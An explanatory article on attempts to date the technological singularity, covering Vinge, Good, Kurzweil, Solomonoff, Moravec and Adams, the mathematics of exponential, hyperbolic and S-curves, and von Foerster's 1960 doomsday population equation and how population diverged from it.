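# Dating the technological singularity: the forecasts, their critics and the "pre-singularity" view of the 2020s

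## What did people mean by the singularity, and what does it take to date it?

The technological singularity is a forecast that technical progress, driven by machines more intelligent than people, will become too fast for people to follow or predict. Mathematicians and computer scientists have discussed the idea since the 1950s, and many of its proponents have named a year or span of years for it. Some mean the moment when a machine first outthinks its builders, while others mean a long period of overwhelming change or the limit of what anyone now alive can foresee. Checking a date requires knowing which meaning it refers to, because a year that is right under one meaning can be wrong by a decade or more under another.

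### Where the word came from

The word "singularity" first appears in this sense in *John von Neumann 1903-1957* (Ulam, 1958), a long account of von Neumann's life and work that the mathematician Stanislaw Ulam wrote for the American Mathematical Society. Von Neumann, a founder of game theory and of modern computing and a friend of Ulam's, had died in February 1957. Ulam recalled one conversation about the "ever accelerating progress of technology", which seemed to be heading for "some essential singularity in the history of the race", a point after which life could not go on in its familiar form. He did not record which of the two men chose the word or the year they spoke, and he did not mention thinking machines. The sentence follows a remark of von Neumann's that people might one day lose interest in science and turn to entirely different things.

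In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1966), the British statistician I. J. Good defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses all the intellectual activities of any person, however clever. Designing machines is one of those activities, so such a machine could design better ones. Good expected an "intelligence explosion" to follow, and thought it more likely than not that someone would build the first ultraintelligent machine before the end of the twentieth century.

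Vernor Vinge, a mathematician at San Diego State University who also wrote science fiction, turned "singularity" into the name of an event. The earliest citation in the Historical Dictionary of Science Fiction's entry for *Singularity* is a short piece he published in the magazine *Omni* in January 1983, where he compared the coming transition to the centre of a black hole. In *The Coming Technological Singularity*, Vinge (1993) described a point where "our models must be discarded and a new reality rules", and predicted that the greater-than-human intelligence that would bring it about would probably appear between 2005 and 2030. That intelligence had to be superhuman, but it could come from a computer program, computer networks that "wake up", people closely joined to their machines, or biological improvement of the brain. He believed von Neumann had still been thinking of ordinary progress,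 and that ordinary progress alone would produce only a glut of technical riches.

The inventor Ray Kurzweil emphasized the speed of technological change. In *The Six Epochs* (Kurzweil Library, 2005), the opening chapter of his book *The Singularity Is Near*, he defined the singularity as a future period in which this change is so rapid, and its effects so deep, that it transforms human life irreversibly. He expected people to merge with their technology rather than fall behind it, and he dated the period to about 2045.

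All later forecasts use two further terms. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can do roughly every kind of mental work that people can do. A superintelligence is an intellect far above the best human minds in nearly every field. Neither boundary is sharp. In *The Singularity May Never Be Near*, the computer scientist Toby Walsh (2016) pointed out that human intelligence covers a range, so a forecaster who speaks of machines passing "the human level" has to choose between the average person and the cleverest who ever lived. He found no such choice in the usual arguments. Vinge separated "weak superhumanity", a mind like ours that runs faster, from a "strong" kind that differs in quality. He doubted that a dog's mind, run at very high speed, would arrive at any human insight even after the equivalent of a thousand years. AGI could therefore exist for some time before any superintelligence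 does, and forecasters disagree about how long.

### Three schools, and why they conflict

By the 2000s the meanings had multiplied. In *An overview of models of technological singularity* (2009), the philosopher and futurist Anders Sandberg counted nine in the literature and found that they fell mainly into three groups. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI and a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, had already divided them into much the same schools of thought in a 2007 post for the institute. He gave each school a modest claim and a strong one.

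The school of accelerating change, to which Yudkowsky assigned Kurzweil, holds that each technological advance speeds up the next, so the next fifty years will bring more change than the last fifty, though people expect about the same amount. In its strong form, the school claims that this acceleration follows smooth curves, so one can predict fairly precisely when a given technology, including AI, will arrive.

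The event horizon school takes its name from the boundary around a black hole, past which an outside observer sees nothing. Yudkowsky identified Vinge as its advocate. Its weaker claim is that minds better than ours will make the future far stranger than more and better gadgets would. Its stronger claim is that predicting what a superhuman mind will do requires being equally intelligent, just as predicting the next move of Deep Blue, the program that beat the world chess champion, requires playing chess at its level.

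He placed himself with Good in the intelligence explosion school. If intelligence produces technology, and technology can improve intelligence, the process feeds itself. In the strong version, each improvement sets off, on average, more than one further improvement of similar size, as in a nuclear chain reaction, so progress quickly leads to superintelligence and need not follow a smooth curve.

Yudkowsky argued that the three modest claims support one another, while the strong ones contradict one another. His example was a forecaster who extends Moore's law (the regular doubling of the number of transistors on a chip) past the arrival of smarter-than-human AI to make a prediction about 2099. The forecast contradicts the event horizon claim, because it requires guessing what superhuman minds will do. It also contradicts the intelligence explosion claim, because progress should outpace Moore's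 law once minds running at the speed of transistors take over the research.

The objection applies only to the part of a curve that lies beyond the first superhuman mind. Vinge could use the steady progress of computer hardware to estimate when that mind would arrive and still hold that the future after it is unpredictable. The objection is a bigger problem for Kurzweil, who dated the singularity some fifteen years after machines that can pass as human in conversation. He answered both parts of it. Kurzweil wrote that looking past the event horizon is difficult, "although not impossible", and that people can reason abstractly enough to make meaningful statements about life beyond it. He also thought that machine designers would keep the acceleration going once it became too fast for human ones. The first answer seems too weak, because people could make meaningful statements about an era without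 being able to predict the year it begins. The second depends on whether better designers merely sustain an existing trend or make it steeper, and in 2005 nobody had the evidence to settle that.

Amnon Eden, who spent years collecting the arguments on both sides, thought all careful accounts of the singularity share acceleration, a break in continuity, and superintelligence. But in *The Singularity Controversy*, Eden (2016) also noted that they disagree on whether the singularity is an event or a period, and a forecaster cannot date the two in the same way.

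### Three growth curves

Most dated forecasts extend a curve, and the date depends heavily on which curve is used. For example, a quantity might stand at 1 today and grow at first by about 2% a year.

Under exponential growth, the doubling time never changes. If y = e^(0.02t), with t in years, y doubles about every 35 years. It eventually becomes enormous, but it is finite at every date.

Under hyperbolic growth, each doubling takes less time than the one before. With y = 1/(1 − 0.02t), the first doubling takes 25 years, the second 12.5, the third 6.25, and so on, and the intervals add up to 50 years. At t = 50 the denominator is zero. Mathematicians call such a point a singularity, and of the three curves only the hyperbola has one.

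An S-curve, or logistic curve, grows almost exponentially at first and then levels off at a ceiling. With a ceiling of 4, the formula is y = 4/(1 + 3e^(−0.0267t)). Growth is fastest when the quantity reaches half the ceiling, after about 41 years, and then slows.

| Years from start | Exponential | Hyperbolic | S-curve |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 5 | 1.11 | 1.11 | 1.10 |
| 10 | 1.22 | 1.25 | 1.21 |
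| 25 | 1.65 | 2.00 | 1.57 |
| 40 | 2.23 | 5.00 | 1.97 |
| 49 | 2.66 | 50.00 | 2.21 |
| 100 | 7.39 | no value | 3.31 |

Sandberg discussed a single equation that covers the first two cases. If X is the stock of knowledge, it grows at the rate gX^φ, where g is a constant and the exponent φ measures how strongly existing knowledge helps produce more. If φ is 1, growth is exponential. If φ is above 1, X reaches infinity at a definite date, which is very sensitive to φ. Starting from X = 1 with g = 0.02, that date is 50 years away if φ is 2, but 500 years away if φ is 1.1. Hardly anyone believes that a real quantity will become infinite, but Sandberg thought such a model may still describe growth well for a while, and that the infinity marks the point where some other process must take over.

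Despite the name of his book, Kurzweil forecast exponential growth (with a rate that itself rises), and he said plainly that the growth rates stay finite. Walsh made the same point as a criticism, arguing that most proponents don't forecast a singularity in the mathematical sense. A hyperbola gives a date because it reaches infinity at a specific time, whereas an exponential looks the same at every point along its length. Even the "knee" where a plotted exponential seems to turn upwards moves when the axes are redrawn. To get a date from an exponential, the forecaster has to choose a level that matters and work out when the curve will reach it. An S-curve does have one special moment, the turning point, and an old FAQ of the Extropians, a futurist group, defined the singularity as that moment, when technology develops fastest. Yudkowsky complained that this was a definition without an argument,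 since nothing in particular follows from reaching that point.

After a decade, the three values in the table are still within about 3% of one another. An observer whose measurements are off by a few per cent could not yet tell whether the quantity will grow to infinity in forty more years or stop growing at four times its original size.

More careful fitting does not remove the difficulty. In *Sigmoids behaving badly*, Sandberg, Armstrong and colleagues (2021) explain that early data on an S-curve reveal a good deal about the growth rate but almost nothing about the ceiling, because whatever will eventually slow the growth has barely begun to act. They constructed a family of S-curves that are perfectly exponential until half the ceiling. Even an unlimited number of exact measurements from that early stretch cannot show where the ceiling lies. They use oil as a cautionary example. In 1956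 M. King Hubbert forecast that world production would peak between 1985 and 2000, and many later authors announced an imminent peak while production kept rising. They found that fitted S-curves tend to place the turning point close to the date of the fit, whatever that date is. A sceptic who fits an S-curve to technical progress and announces that the slowdown has arrived therefore has no better grounds than an enthusiast who fits an exponential.

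### What a dated forecast needs

To date the singularity from a trend, a forecaster needs a quantity to track, a rule for extending it, a threshold, and a test of whether the event has happened.

The quantity has to be something people can measure, and intelligence is hard to measure. Walsh noted that whether intelligence grows exponentially depends entirely on the scale, since the same progress becomes a straight line on a logarithmic scale. Forecasters have therefore usually tracked something easier to measure, such as the speed or price of computers, and assumed that intelligence would follow. The rule for extending the quantity is one of the curves above, together with some reason to think that the causes of past growth will persist.

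Thresholds have caused at least as much trouble. Vinge reported that participants at an August 1992 workshop debated how far computers were from the raw power of the human brain. One minority thought the largest machines were within a factor of a thousand. Another suspected that single neurons compute far more than people generally believed, in which case the gap might be a factor of ten billion. A thousandfold gap takes about 10 doublings to close, and a ten-billionfold gap takes about 33. Even if both groups had assumed that computing power would double every year, the first should have expected parity in 2002 and the second in 2025.

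The part of a forecast that people most often leave out is a test for whether the singularity has happened. Good's definition is too strict to use, because a machine fails it if any person still beats it at a single intellectual activity. Vinge instead listed symptoms, such as automation taking over higher and higher levels of work and radical ideas becoming commonplace ever faster. He also said that if the singularity were not going to happen, hardware progress would begin to level off in the early 2000s and nothing would ever "wake up". These signs are useful, but they come in degrees, and two honest observers could read them differently. Kurzweil had a fairly definite test for human-level AI, the Turing test, which requires a computer's conversation to be indistinguishable from a person's. For the singularity itself, he offered a joke in an imagined dialogue at the end of his chapter,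 that you will know it is coming when you have a million e-mails in your inbox.

Kurzweil's forecasts also show how two definitions yield two dates from the same data. He expected computers to pass the Turing test by the end of the 2020s. Vinge thought the singularity would come with the creation of machines more intelligent than people, which he expected shortly after machines that equalled them. Kurzweil's curves therefore give a date around 2030 under Vinge's definition. Kurzweil himself chose 2045 because he was dating the transformation of human life as a whole.

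## Who first put a date on it, and how?

The American historian Henry Adams has a good claim to be first. Decades before anyone built an electronic computer, he extrapolated the growth of mechanical and electric power and arrived at the year 1921. Later forecasters instead dated the arrival of machines more intelligent than people, and most based their dates on the falling price of computing.

### Adams: coal, then a square root

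In *A Law of Acceleration* (1904), a chapter of his autobiography, Adams used coal to measure social progress. He roughly estimated that the useful power the world drew from coal had doubled every ten years between 1840 and 1900, partly because engines in 1900 got three or four times as much power from each ton. He applied the same rate to steamships. A traveller in 1905 could cross the ocean on a ship of 30,000 horsepower, and halving that figure every decade gives 234 horsepower for 1835, which he thought accurate enough. He had no statistics from before about 1820, but suggested a doubling time of 25 or 50 years for the eighteenth century and remarked that the exact period mattered little once people admitted the acceleration.

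A doubling time that shrinks from 50 years to 10 means growth faster than exponential. Adams expressed this as a "formula of squares", in which each century's force is the square of the previous century's, but conceded that any other formula would do as well. He named no year for a break. He wrote that one more generation of such growth would require "a new social mind", and that every American alive in 2000 would know how to control unlimited power. John Stuart Mill and two generations of readers had expected growth to settle into a stationary state. Adams replied that the discovery of radium had shown that the supply of force was inexhaustible, but he allowed that if the mind grew like a vegetable, it would have to reach a limit.

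Adams gave a date five years later, in an essay he finished on 1 January 1909, which appears in *The Degradation of the Democratic Dogma*. He borrowed the "rule of phase" from the physicist Willard Gibbs. Ice turns to water, and water to steam, at critical points, and Adams treated human thought as a substance that changes just as abruptly. In his scheme, a Religious Phase lasted until about 1600. A Mechanical Phase began with Galileo, Bacon and Descartes and ended about 1900. An Electric Phase would follow, then an Ethereal Phase in which people would think in pure mathematics.

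To find a law for the speed of these changes, he first tried a comet falling towards the sun. But the comet accelerates too slowly, since by his estimate society's power had doubled ten times between 1800 and 1900. He then used what he called the electric law of squares. Each phase moves at the square of the previous phase's speed, so it should last only the square root of the time. Squaring the Mechanical Phase's 300 years gives 90,000 years for the Religious Phase before it. Taking square roots gives the lengths of the later phases, shown below. The variant lets the Mechanical Phase last another century.

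| Phase | Main version | Variant |
|---|---|---|
| Mechanical, from 1600 | 300 years, to 1900 | 400 years, to 2000 |
| Electric | √300 ≈ 17.3 years, to 1917 | √400 = 20 years, to 2020 |
| Ethereal | √17.3 ≈ 4.2 years, to 1921 | √20 ≈ 4.5 years, to about 2025 |

Adams rounded the Electric Phase up to seventeen and a half years, which does not affect the final date. By his calculation, thought would reach "the limit of its possibilities" in 1921.

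The arithmetic is correct, but the rule has no physical meaning, because the square root of a length of time depends on the unit. If time is counted in months, the Mechanical Phase lasted 3,600 months, the Electric Phase should last 60, and the whole sequence ends in 1905. If it is counted in decades, the sequence ends around 1978. The sequence also has no natural end. Repeated square roots of 300 go 17.3, 4.2, 2.0, 1.4 and so on towards 1, so every later phase would last at least a year and the total would grow without limit. Adams's series ends in 1921 only because he had no more phases to name, unlike a hyperbola, which reaches infinity at a definite time.

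Adams thought that extending the Mechanical Phase by another century would make little difference. It lengthens the last phase only from 4.2 years to 4.5, but it delays the end of the series by 104 years. He also considered ending the Mechanical Phase at about 1870, when the dynamo came into use, but his rule would then end the sequence in 1890, nearly two decades before he wrote. He said he was guessing "merely for the amusement of guessing", and he left open what would follow. Thought might stop moving for an indefinitely long time, or people might gain control of cosmic forces, with results as surprising as the change of water into vapour. He did not mention intelligent machines in either case.

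### Good's opinion

Good, who drafted his essay in 1963 and revised it in 1964, thought an ultraintelligent machine would more likely than not be built before 2001. He described his conclusions as "primarily the opinions of the writer" and did not extrapolate them from a trend. He had made a narrower guess in a 1959 report, which the grantmaker Open Philanthropy (2016) quotes in a review of old AI forecasts. There he estimated that "a really useful artificial brain" would take 20 years, multiplied or divided by one and a half, if people managed it within a century at all. That puts it between about 1972 and 1989.

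In the later essay, Good gave several reasons why the machine might come fairly soon. He expected that by about 1980, people working closely with computers would have achieved enough to attract large grants. Large computers would by then run at a billion pulses a second, perhaps a million times faster than the brain. Because the brain has billions of neurons working at once, he thought the machine would probably have to be "ultraparallel" too, most likely a vast artificial neural network. He estimated that simulating all of a person's neurons would cost a hundred billion dollars, at ten dollars per artificial neuron.

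The difficulty was raising the money. Good took an estimate that the economist John Maynard Keynes had been worth at least £100,000 million to the world, called this sum a keynes, and valued an ultraintelligent machine at a million keynes. He doubted that anyone would put up more than a thousandth of one keynes before seeing the machine work. He also thought it fairly probable that if engineers could build a machine with ordinary human intelligence, they could build an ultraintelligent one for twice the money. On that view, human-level AI and superintelligence are hardly separated, so a single date can serve for both. But none of this gives a particular year, and "within the twentieth century" is best read as a measure of his confidence.

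### Solomonoff's equation

Ray Solomonoff, a physicist by training who worked on the theory of machine learning, made an actual calculation. *The time scale of artificial intelligence* (Solomonoff, 1985) describes seven milestones, A to G. Milestone A was the 1956 Dartmouth summer meeting, where modern AI research began. Milestone B was a general theory of problem solving, C was a machine that could usefully work on improving itself, and D was a machine that could read almost any English text and use what it had read. Milestone E was a machine with roughly human problem-solving ability in its own fields, F was a machine as capable as the entire computer science community, and G was a machine many times as capable as that community.

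The step from F to G has its own mathematics. Let c be the size of the computer science community, human and artificial together, with c = 1 at the start. Let x be the computing power that a dollar buys, also starting at 1, and let R be the rate of spending on artificial researchers. Solomonoff assumed:

dc/dt = Rx

d(ln x)/dt = Ac

Under the first equation, money buys new researchers at the going price. Under the second, computing gets cheaper at a rate proportional to the number of researchers working on it. In 1985 the price was halving about every four years, which fixes A at (ln 2)/4, or 0.173. Combining the two gives

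dc/dt = A(c² − 1)/2 + R.

Once c is large, its growth depends on its square, so the growth is hyperbolic and c reaches infinity at a definite time. If a year's budget would buy a tenth of a full artificial community at starting prices (R = 0.1), this takes about 11 years. It takes 4.6 years with ten times the budget and 21.5 years with a tenth of it. For R = 0.1, the community doubles in about five years, grows tenfold in nearly ten, and passes a hundredfold only about six weeks before c reaches infinity. Solomonoff did not believe c would actually become infinite, since infinities in science usually mean that the equations have broken down. But he thought it very likely that the community would grow by a factor of at least 100 within the 11 years, which was his Milestone G.

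To get a calendar date, he guessed that hardware with the power of a human brain cost $10 million in 1985. Ten thousand such machines, enough to match the computer science community, would then have cost $100 billion. With the price halving every four years, it would fall a thousandfold in about 40 years, so in 2025 the ten thousand machines would cost $100 million. Spending $10 million a year would give R = 0.1. Adding 11 years gives a date of about 2036, which he never printed but which follows directly from his figures.

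This calculation assumes that the software will be ready when the hardware is. Solomonoff considered Milestone B the critical bottleneck and thought it could take anywhere from 1 to 50 years, with 2 to 25 much more likely. If it had taken 25 years, until 2010, his other intervals would put Milestone F between about 2028 and 2033, several years after the hardware became affordable. In an afterthought, he admitted that he might have underestimated the price of a brain's worth of hardware by a factor of 3 to 10, which would add 6 to 13 years at his assumed rate of progress. He expected a second error to offset this one, because fewer than ten thousand brains' worth of hardware might be enough. The parts of one large machine can share information far more fully than separate scientists do.

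### Vinge's window

In *Miscellaneous nonfiction, and a bibliography*, Vinge calls his January 1983 *Omni* article his "first in-print fling at the Singularity". In the passage that the Historical Dictionary of Science Fiction quotes from it, he gives no date more specific than "soon". As evidence, he wrote that the prospect of superhuman intelligence already troubled some of his fellow science-fiction writers, because it made realistic stories about an interstellar future impossible.

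Ten years later he gave specific dates. In *Technological Singularity*, a text of his talk at a NASA symposium, Vinge (1993) expected greater-than-human intelligence within thirty years, based on the "amazingly steady curve" of hardware progress. The writer Charles Platt had pointed out to him that AI enthusiasts had been making claims like this for thirty years, so Vinge fixed the dates by adding that he would be surprised if the event came before 2005 or after 2030. He didn't explain how he chose those years, but they are close to another estimate in the essay. Most participants at a 1992 workshop on thinking machines accepted the roboticist Hans Moravec's estimate that computers would match the brain's raw power in ten to forty years, between 2002 and 2032. Vinge expected the software to take much trial and error, so he thought self-aware machines would appear only after hardware had moved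 well past the brain.

Three of Vinge's four routes to superhuman intelligence depend on computer hardware, and the fourth is biological improvement of the brain. Vinge suspected that amplifying human intelligence would be much easier than building AI from nothing, because evolution had already solved the hardest problems. He wrote that a person with a doctorate and a good workstation could probably already get top marks on any written intelligence test. He recommended mixed teams of people and programs in chess tournaments, and thought the internet was advancing fastest of the human-machine combinations. Including such combinations makes the forecast broader and harder to check, since nobody can say exactly when a person aided by computers becomes a superhuman intelligence.

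He thought one sign of the singularity's approach would be the automation of higher-level jobs, which would finally bring the long-predicted technological unemployment and leave truly productive work to a shrinking elite. Another would be that other creative workers would come to share science-fiction writers' difficulty in seeing past the near future. He had already heard comic-book writers worry about how to be spectacular when ordinary technology could produce any visible effect. In the meantime, critics of machine intelligence would go on getting good press. The last step might surprise even the researchers responsible, who would think they were "just tweaking some parameters". He would count a levelling-off in hardware as evidence against the singularity, and he thought it would result from a failure to automate the design work that further improvement needed.

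### Moravec: from the retina to the brain

Moravec did the most careful work on hardware. *When will computer hardware match the human brain?* (Moravec, 1998) begins with the retina, a part of the nervous system that scientists understand well and whose job robot vision programs can imitate.

About a million nerve fibres leave the human retina, and each signals an edge or a movement in one small patch of the image roughly ten times a second. A vision program needs about 100 instructions for each such detection, so matching the retina would therefore take a billion instructions per second, or 1,000 MIPS (millions of instructions per second). The whole brain is about 100,000 times as large as the retina, so Moravec estimated that matching it would take 100 million MIPS, or 100 trillion instructions per second.

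He checked his estimate of the brain's computing power against chess. Deep Blue, the machine that beat Garry Kasparov in 1997, processed chess moves as fast as a 3-million-MIPS computer would. That was about a thirtieth of his estimate for the brain, and he found it plausible that Kasparov could apply a thirtieth of his brainpower to chess. This is weak support, because nobody had measured that fraction. If the brain estimate had been ten times higher, one part in 300 would have sounded just as reasonable.

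The largest supercomputers of 1998 were already within a factor of 100 of the target, but Moravec argued that nobody would tie up a $20 million machine to do what any person could do. Humanlike machines would make economic sense once their "brains" cost about $1,000. In 1990 that sum bought 1 MIPS, so the price of computing power had to fall by a factor of 100 million, which takes 26.6 doublings of computing power per dollar. Moravec reported doubling times of two years after the war, 18 months in the 1980s and 12 months in the late 1990s. Counting from 1990, these give dates of 2043, 2030 and 2017. His own forecast, that such power would reach home computers before 2030, is closest to the 18-month case.

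He had been making forecasts of this kind for over twenty years. In *Today's Computers, Intelligent Machines and Our Future*, from 1978, he had thought that engineers could close a millionfold gap between computers and intelligent nervous systems in ten years. Moravec (2004), in *Robot Predictions Evolution*, explained how the estimates changed:

| When | Operations per second for a brain | Who would supply them | When expected |
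|---|---|---|---|
| 1974 | 1 trillion | A project on the scale of Apollo | In about 10 years |
| End of the 1970s | 1 trillion | An effort like that of the weapons laboratories | In about 20 years |
| Mid-1980s | 10 trillion | A $10,000 computer | About 2020 or 2030 |
| Late 1990s | 100 trillion | A $1,000 personal computer | About 2030 |

The technical input that changed between the last two rows was how Moravec scaled up from the retina to the brain. In the 1980s he scaled by the number of neurons, and in the 1990s by volume, because neurons in the brain tend to be much larger than those in the retina. This raised the target tenfold, but the date barely moved because computing costs had started to fall faster. Even the 1980s target doesn't match the neuron counts he printed in 1998 (100 million in the retina, 100 billion in the brain), which give a ratio of a thousand and a target of only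 1 trillion. Over the thirty years, his assumptions about who would pay delayed the forecast date more than his assumptions about the brain did.

Moravec's 1988 and 1998 forecasts give almost the same date for a $1,000 computer with enough raw power for a humanlike mind. Comparing 2010 with 2040 makes the slip look larger because the first date is for an expensive computer and the second is for a working robot. In his 1988 book *Mind Children*, Moravec expected $10 million supercomputers to reach 10 trillion operations per second before 2010, and $1,000 personal computers to do so by 2030. The year 2040 comes from a separate schedule for robots. *Robots Inherit Human Minds*, from the mid-1990s, describes four generations of about a decade each, the first from 2000 to 2010 with reptile-scale computing, so the fourth would end around 2040.

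The supercomputer forecast came true six years before its 2010 deadline. By 2004 Virginia Tech had joined 1,100 Macintosh computers into a machine that cost about six million dollars and ran at over 10 trillion operations per second. But no humanlike machine had followed by 2010. Moravec could reply that robotics researchers had no access to such computers, and that the vehicles his own company was building had about the brainpower of a guppy. He held that AI had stalled between 1960 and 1990 because its researchers had only 1-MIPS machines, and that reading, speech and driving programs began to work once they got more computing power. His former adviser John McCarthy had believed that existing computers were fast enough and that the field needed theoretical breakthroughs.

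In an exchange between Hanson and Moravec (1998), the economist Robin Hanson asked whose computer sets the pace of AI progress. If it is the median researcher's, a funder could speed up the field by firing most researchers and giving supercomputers to the rest. If it is the largest machine available, human-level AI should arrive once supercomputers are powerful enough, and the date given by the $1,000 threshold is about two decades too late. The objection exposes the weakest part of the method. A price curve can show when a given amount of computing will be affordable, but linking that amount to intelligence requires separate evidence.

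### Which dates have passed

The philosopher Nick Bostrom's *How Long Before Superintelligence?* (1998) also used estimates of the brain's processing power and hardware trends, and argued for superhuman AI within the first third of the 21st century. Four forecasters thus arrived at dates between about 2030 and 2040, but their agreement is weaker evidence than it seems, because all four assumed computing would keep getting cheaper and Vinge cited Moravec directly. Heinz von Foerster's 1960 date of November 2026, which has also passed, was based on world population, not computers. In the table, "open" means only that the deadline has not yet arrived.

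| Author | Year | Date | Quantity tracked | Threshold | December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adams | 1909 | 1921, or about 2025 | Length of historical phases | Thought reaches its limit | Both passed, unmet |
| Good | 1966 | By the end of 2000 | None | Ultraintelligent machine | Passed, unmet |
| Solomonoff | 1985 | About 2036 | Price of computing | AI 100 times the computer science community | Open |
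| Moravec | 1988 | Before 2010 | Price of computing | 10 trillion operations per second for $10 million | Passed, met by 2004 |
| Vinge | 1993 | 2005 to 2030 | Computer hardware | Greater-than-human intelligence | Open |
| Moravec | Mid-1990s | About 2040 | Generations of robots | Robots that surpass people | Open |
| Moravec | 1998 | Before 2030 | Price of computing | 100 trillion instructions per second in a home computer | Open |
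| Bostrom | 1998 | By about 2033 | Computer hardware | Superhuman AI | Open |

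## Can a date be read off a growth curve that runs to infinity?

A forecaster who fits a hyperbola to history gets a date without choosing a threshold. In 1960 three researchers did this using two thousand years of world population and arrived at 13 November 2026. Population fell below their curve in the 1990s, and the day passed uneventfully. Later researchers have fitted similar curves to economic output and to lists of historical turning points, and most of their dates fall between 2027 and 2080.

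The date follows from assuming that population, N, grows at a rate proportional to its own square. If c is a constant and t* is the date when the formula breaks down:

dN/dt = cN², so d(1/N)/dt = −c

1/N = c(t* − t), so N = 1/[c(t* − t)]

Since 1/N falls by the same amount every year, it eventually reaches zero, and at that moment N is infinite. Each doubling of N takes half the time left before that moment.

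*Finite-time singularity in the dynamics of the world population* (Johansen and Sornette, 2001) sets out a reason for the square that the economist Michael Kremer proposed in 1993. More people have more ideas, so the percentage growth rate of technology is proportional to population. For most of history, better technology fed more people instead of making each person richer, so the percentage growth rate of population was proportional to population too. The number of people added each year was that rate times the population, N, so it was proportional to N².

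### The doomsday equation

Heinz von Foerster was a physicist in the electrical engineering department of the University of Illinois. Von Foerster, Mora and Amiot (1960) began *Doomsday* with births minus deaths per person, which they called productivity. If productivity is constant, a population grows exponentially. If animals compete for food, productivity falls as their numbers rise and the population follows an S-curve, as fruit flies in milk bottles do. They argued that people, however, can communicate and form coalitions, until humanity as a whole is playing a two-person game against nature. They therefore assumed that human productivity rises with numbers, in proportion to N^(1/k), and estimated k from the data.

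They collected 24 estimates of world population between the time of Christ and 1958, left the 1958 figure out of the calculation, and fitted the curve by least squares. The best value of k was 0.990, give or take 0.009, which is almost exactly the simple case where growth depends on the square. Their equation for the population in year t was

N = 1.79 × 10¹¹ / (2026.87 − t)^0.99

with a typical error of about 7%. By this formula, population passes 10 billion in 2008, 100 billion early in 2025 and a trillion in September 2026. Anyone who wanted to know when the population would become impossibly large would therefore get nearly the same answer whatever level they considered impossible.

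The decimal .87 corresponds to 13 November, a Friday in 2026 and von Foerster's birthday. According to Sciencing's *How A 1960's Physicist Predicted The World Is Going To End*, he supposedly chose the day as a joke. The calculated uncertainty was five and a half years either way, so the estimate was too imprecise to identify a particular day.

Von Foerster and colleagues also asked how accurately earlier rulers could have predicted the date using the same equation and the population figures of their own time. Charlemagne would have been within 300 years, Elizabeth I within 110 and Napoleon within 30. These errors are roughly a quarter of the time then remaining for Charlemagne and Elizabeth, and a seventh for Napoleon. The exercise shows that the curve had been fairly stable for a thousand years, but nobody in 1960 could infer from Napoleon's accuracy whether it would stay that way.

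The paper was partly a satire of a dispute between optimists, who trusted technology to feed everyone, and pessimists, who expected famine. Its three authors agreed with the optimists about food, because technology had kept pace with population for a hundred generations and would probably do so for three more. They wrote that their great-great-grandchildren would not starve but would be "squeezed to death". They seriously proposed a "peoplo-stat", a social mechanism for holding population steady, which at the time meant cutting the birth rate by about half, to a little over two children per family.

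### How population left the curve

The equation did well for more than thirty years. The table compares it with real population, in billions.

| Year | Real population | 1960 equation |
|---|---|---|
| 1927 | 2.0 | 1.9 |
| 1960 | 3.0 | 2.8 |
| 1974 | 4.0 | 3.5 |
| 1987 | 5.0 | 4.7 |
| 2000 | 6.1 | 6.9 |
| 2011 | 7.0 | 11.6 |
| 2025 | 8.2 | 96 |

At first the equation underestimated world population. The mathematician Brad Willms noted in *Doomsday, Friday November 13, 2026; Is it Really Coming?* that population was still above the predicted level in 1994, halfway to the date. IBTimes UK's *Another Doomsday?* (2026) puts the start of population's lag behind the equation at around 1993.

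The trend had broken a generation before that. *Modeling the Human Trajectory* (Roodman, 2020) points out that world population growth peaked at 2.1% a year in 1968. It has since fallen by half. The equation predicted only 1.7% for 1968, so population stayed above the curve for years after growth began to slow. But it predicted growth of 3% by 1994 and more than 50% by 2025. Someone who checked only total population would have thought the forecast was succeeding until the mid-1990s, although the problem was visible in the growth rate by about 1980.

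Growth slowed because people had fewer children. IBTimes UK reported that the world's birth rate is now slightly less than half its 1960 level. The cut that von Foerster's team asked for therefore happened without a "peoplo-stat", the team's proposed mechanism for controlling population. The United Nations now expects population to peak near 10.3 billion in the mid-2080s, according to Correio do Estado's *Cientistas fazem previsão assustadora sobre o fim do mundo* (2026).

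When the predicted date came, UA.News' *Von Foerster's 2026 humanity collapse prediction did not come true* (2026) quoted the historian Alan MacEachern as saying that the calculations had for a time been more accurate than most demographers' forecasts. The article describes the model as exponential, which understates its error. Exponential growth at the record rate of 2.1% a year would have raised the population from 3 billion in 1960 to about 12 billion by 2026.

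### Later fits and their dates

Johansen and Sornette, two geophysicists who had studied how materials crack and stock markets crash, repeated the exercise with United Nations figures for the years 0 to 1998. A plain power law, the general form of the 1960 equation, reached infinity in 2078. They then added oscillations that get shorter as the final date approaches, a pattern they had seen before crashes. The best fit gave 2056, and a second solution gave 2079. To test the result, they removed a few points from either end of the data and got 2052 plus or minus 10 years. That range excludes the series that stopped in 1970, because its result disagreed with the others.

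They found a similar date, 2053, in two centuries of the Dow Jones share index. The same curve predicted that the index would reach 36,000 to 40,000 between 2018 and 2020. The index first closed above 36,000 in late 2021 and above 40,000 in 2024, so the forecast was a few years early.

David Roodman, working for Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving), modelled the value of everything the world produces in a year. His series begins in 10,000 BCE with 4 million people living on $400 a year each, or $1.6 billion, and ends in 2019 with about $74 trillion. Earlier researchers had treated departures from a smooth curve as errors. Roodman's model instead adds random shocks that affect later growth, so a plague or an early invention can shift the rest of history. When he ran it many times from 10,000 BCE, output became infinite by 3000 BCE in one run and had not done so by 5000 CE in others.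 The median year was 1527. Starting from actual output in 2019, the median was 2047, with a 95% range of 16 years either way.

Roodman then tested the model by fitting it to the data before a given year and simulating the next value. Actual output in 1820, 1870 and 1913 was higher than in at least 90% of the simulations, and output since 1990 was consistently low relative to the simulations. A good model's misses would be scattered at random. Roodman concluded that nineteenth-century growth had broken with the past, and that recent growth has been slower and steadier than earlier history would suggest. The smooth version of his curve puts world output at $500 trillion in 2037, which would require growth of about 11% a year from 2019. Output doubled from 2000 to 2019, growing at less than 4% a year.

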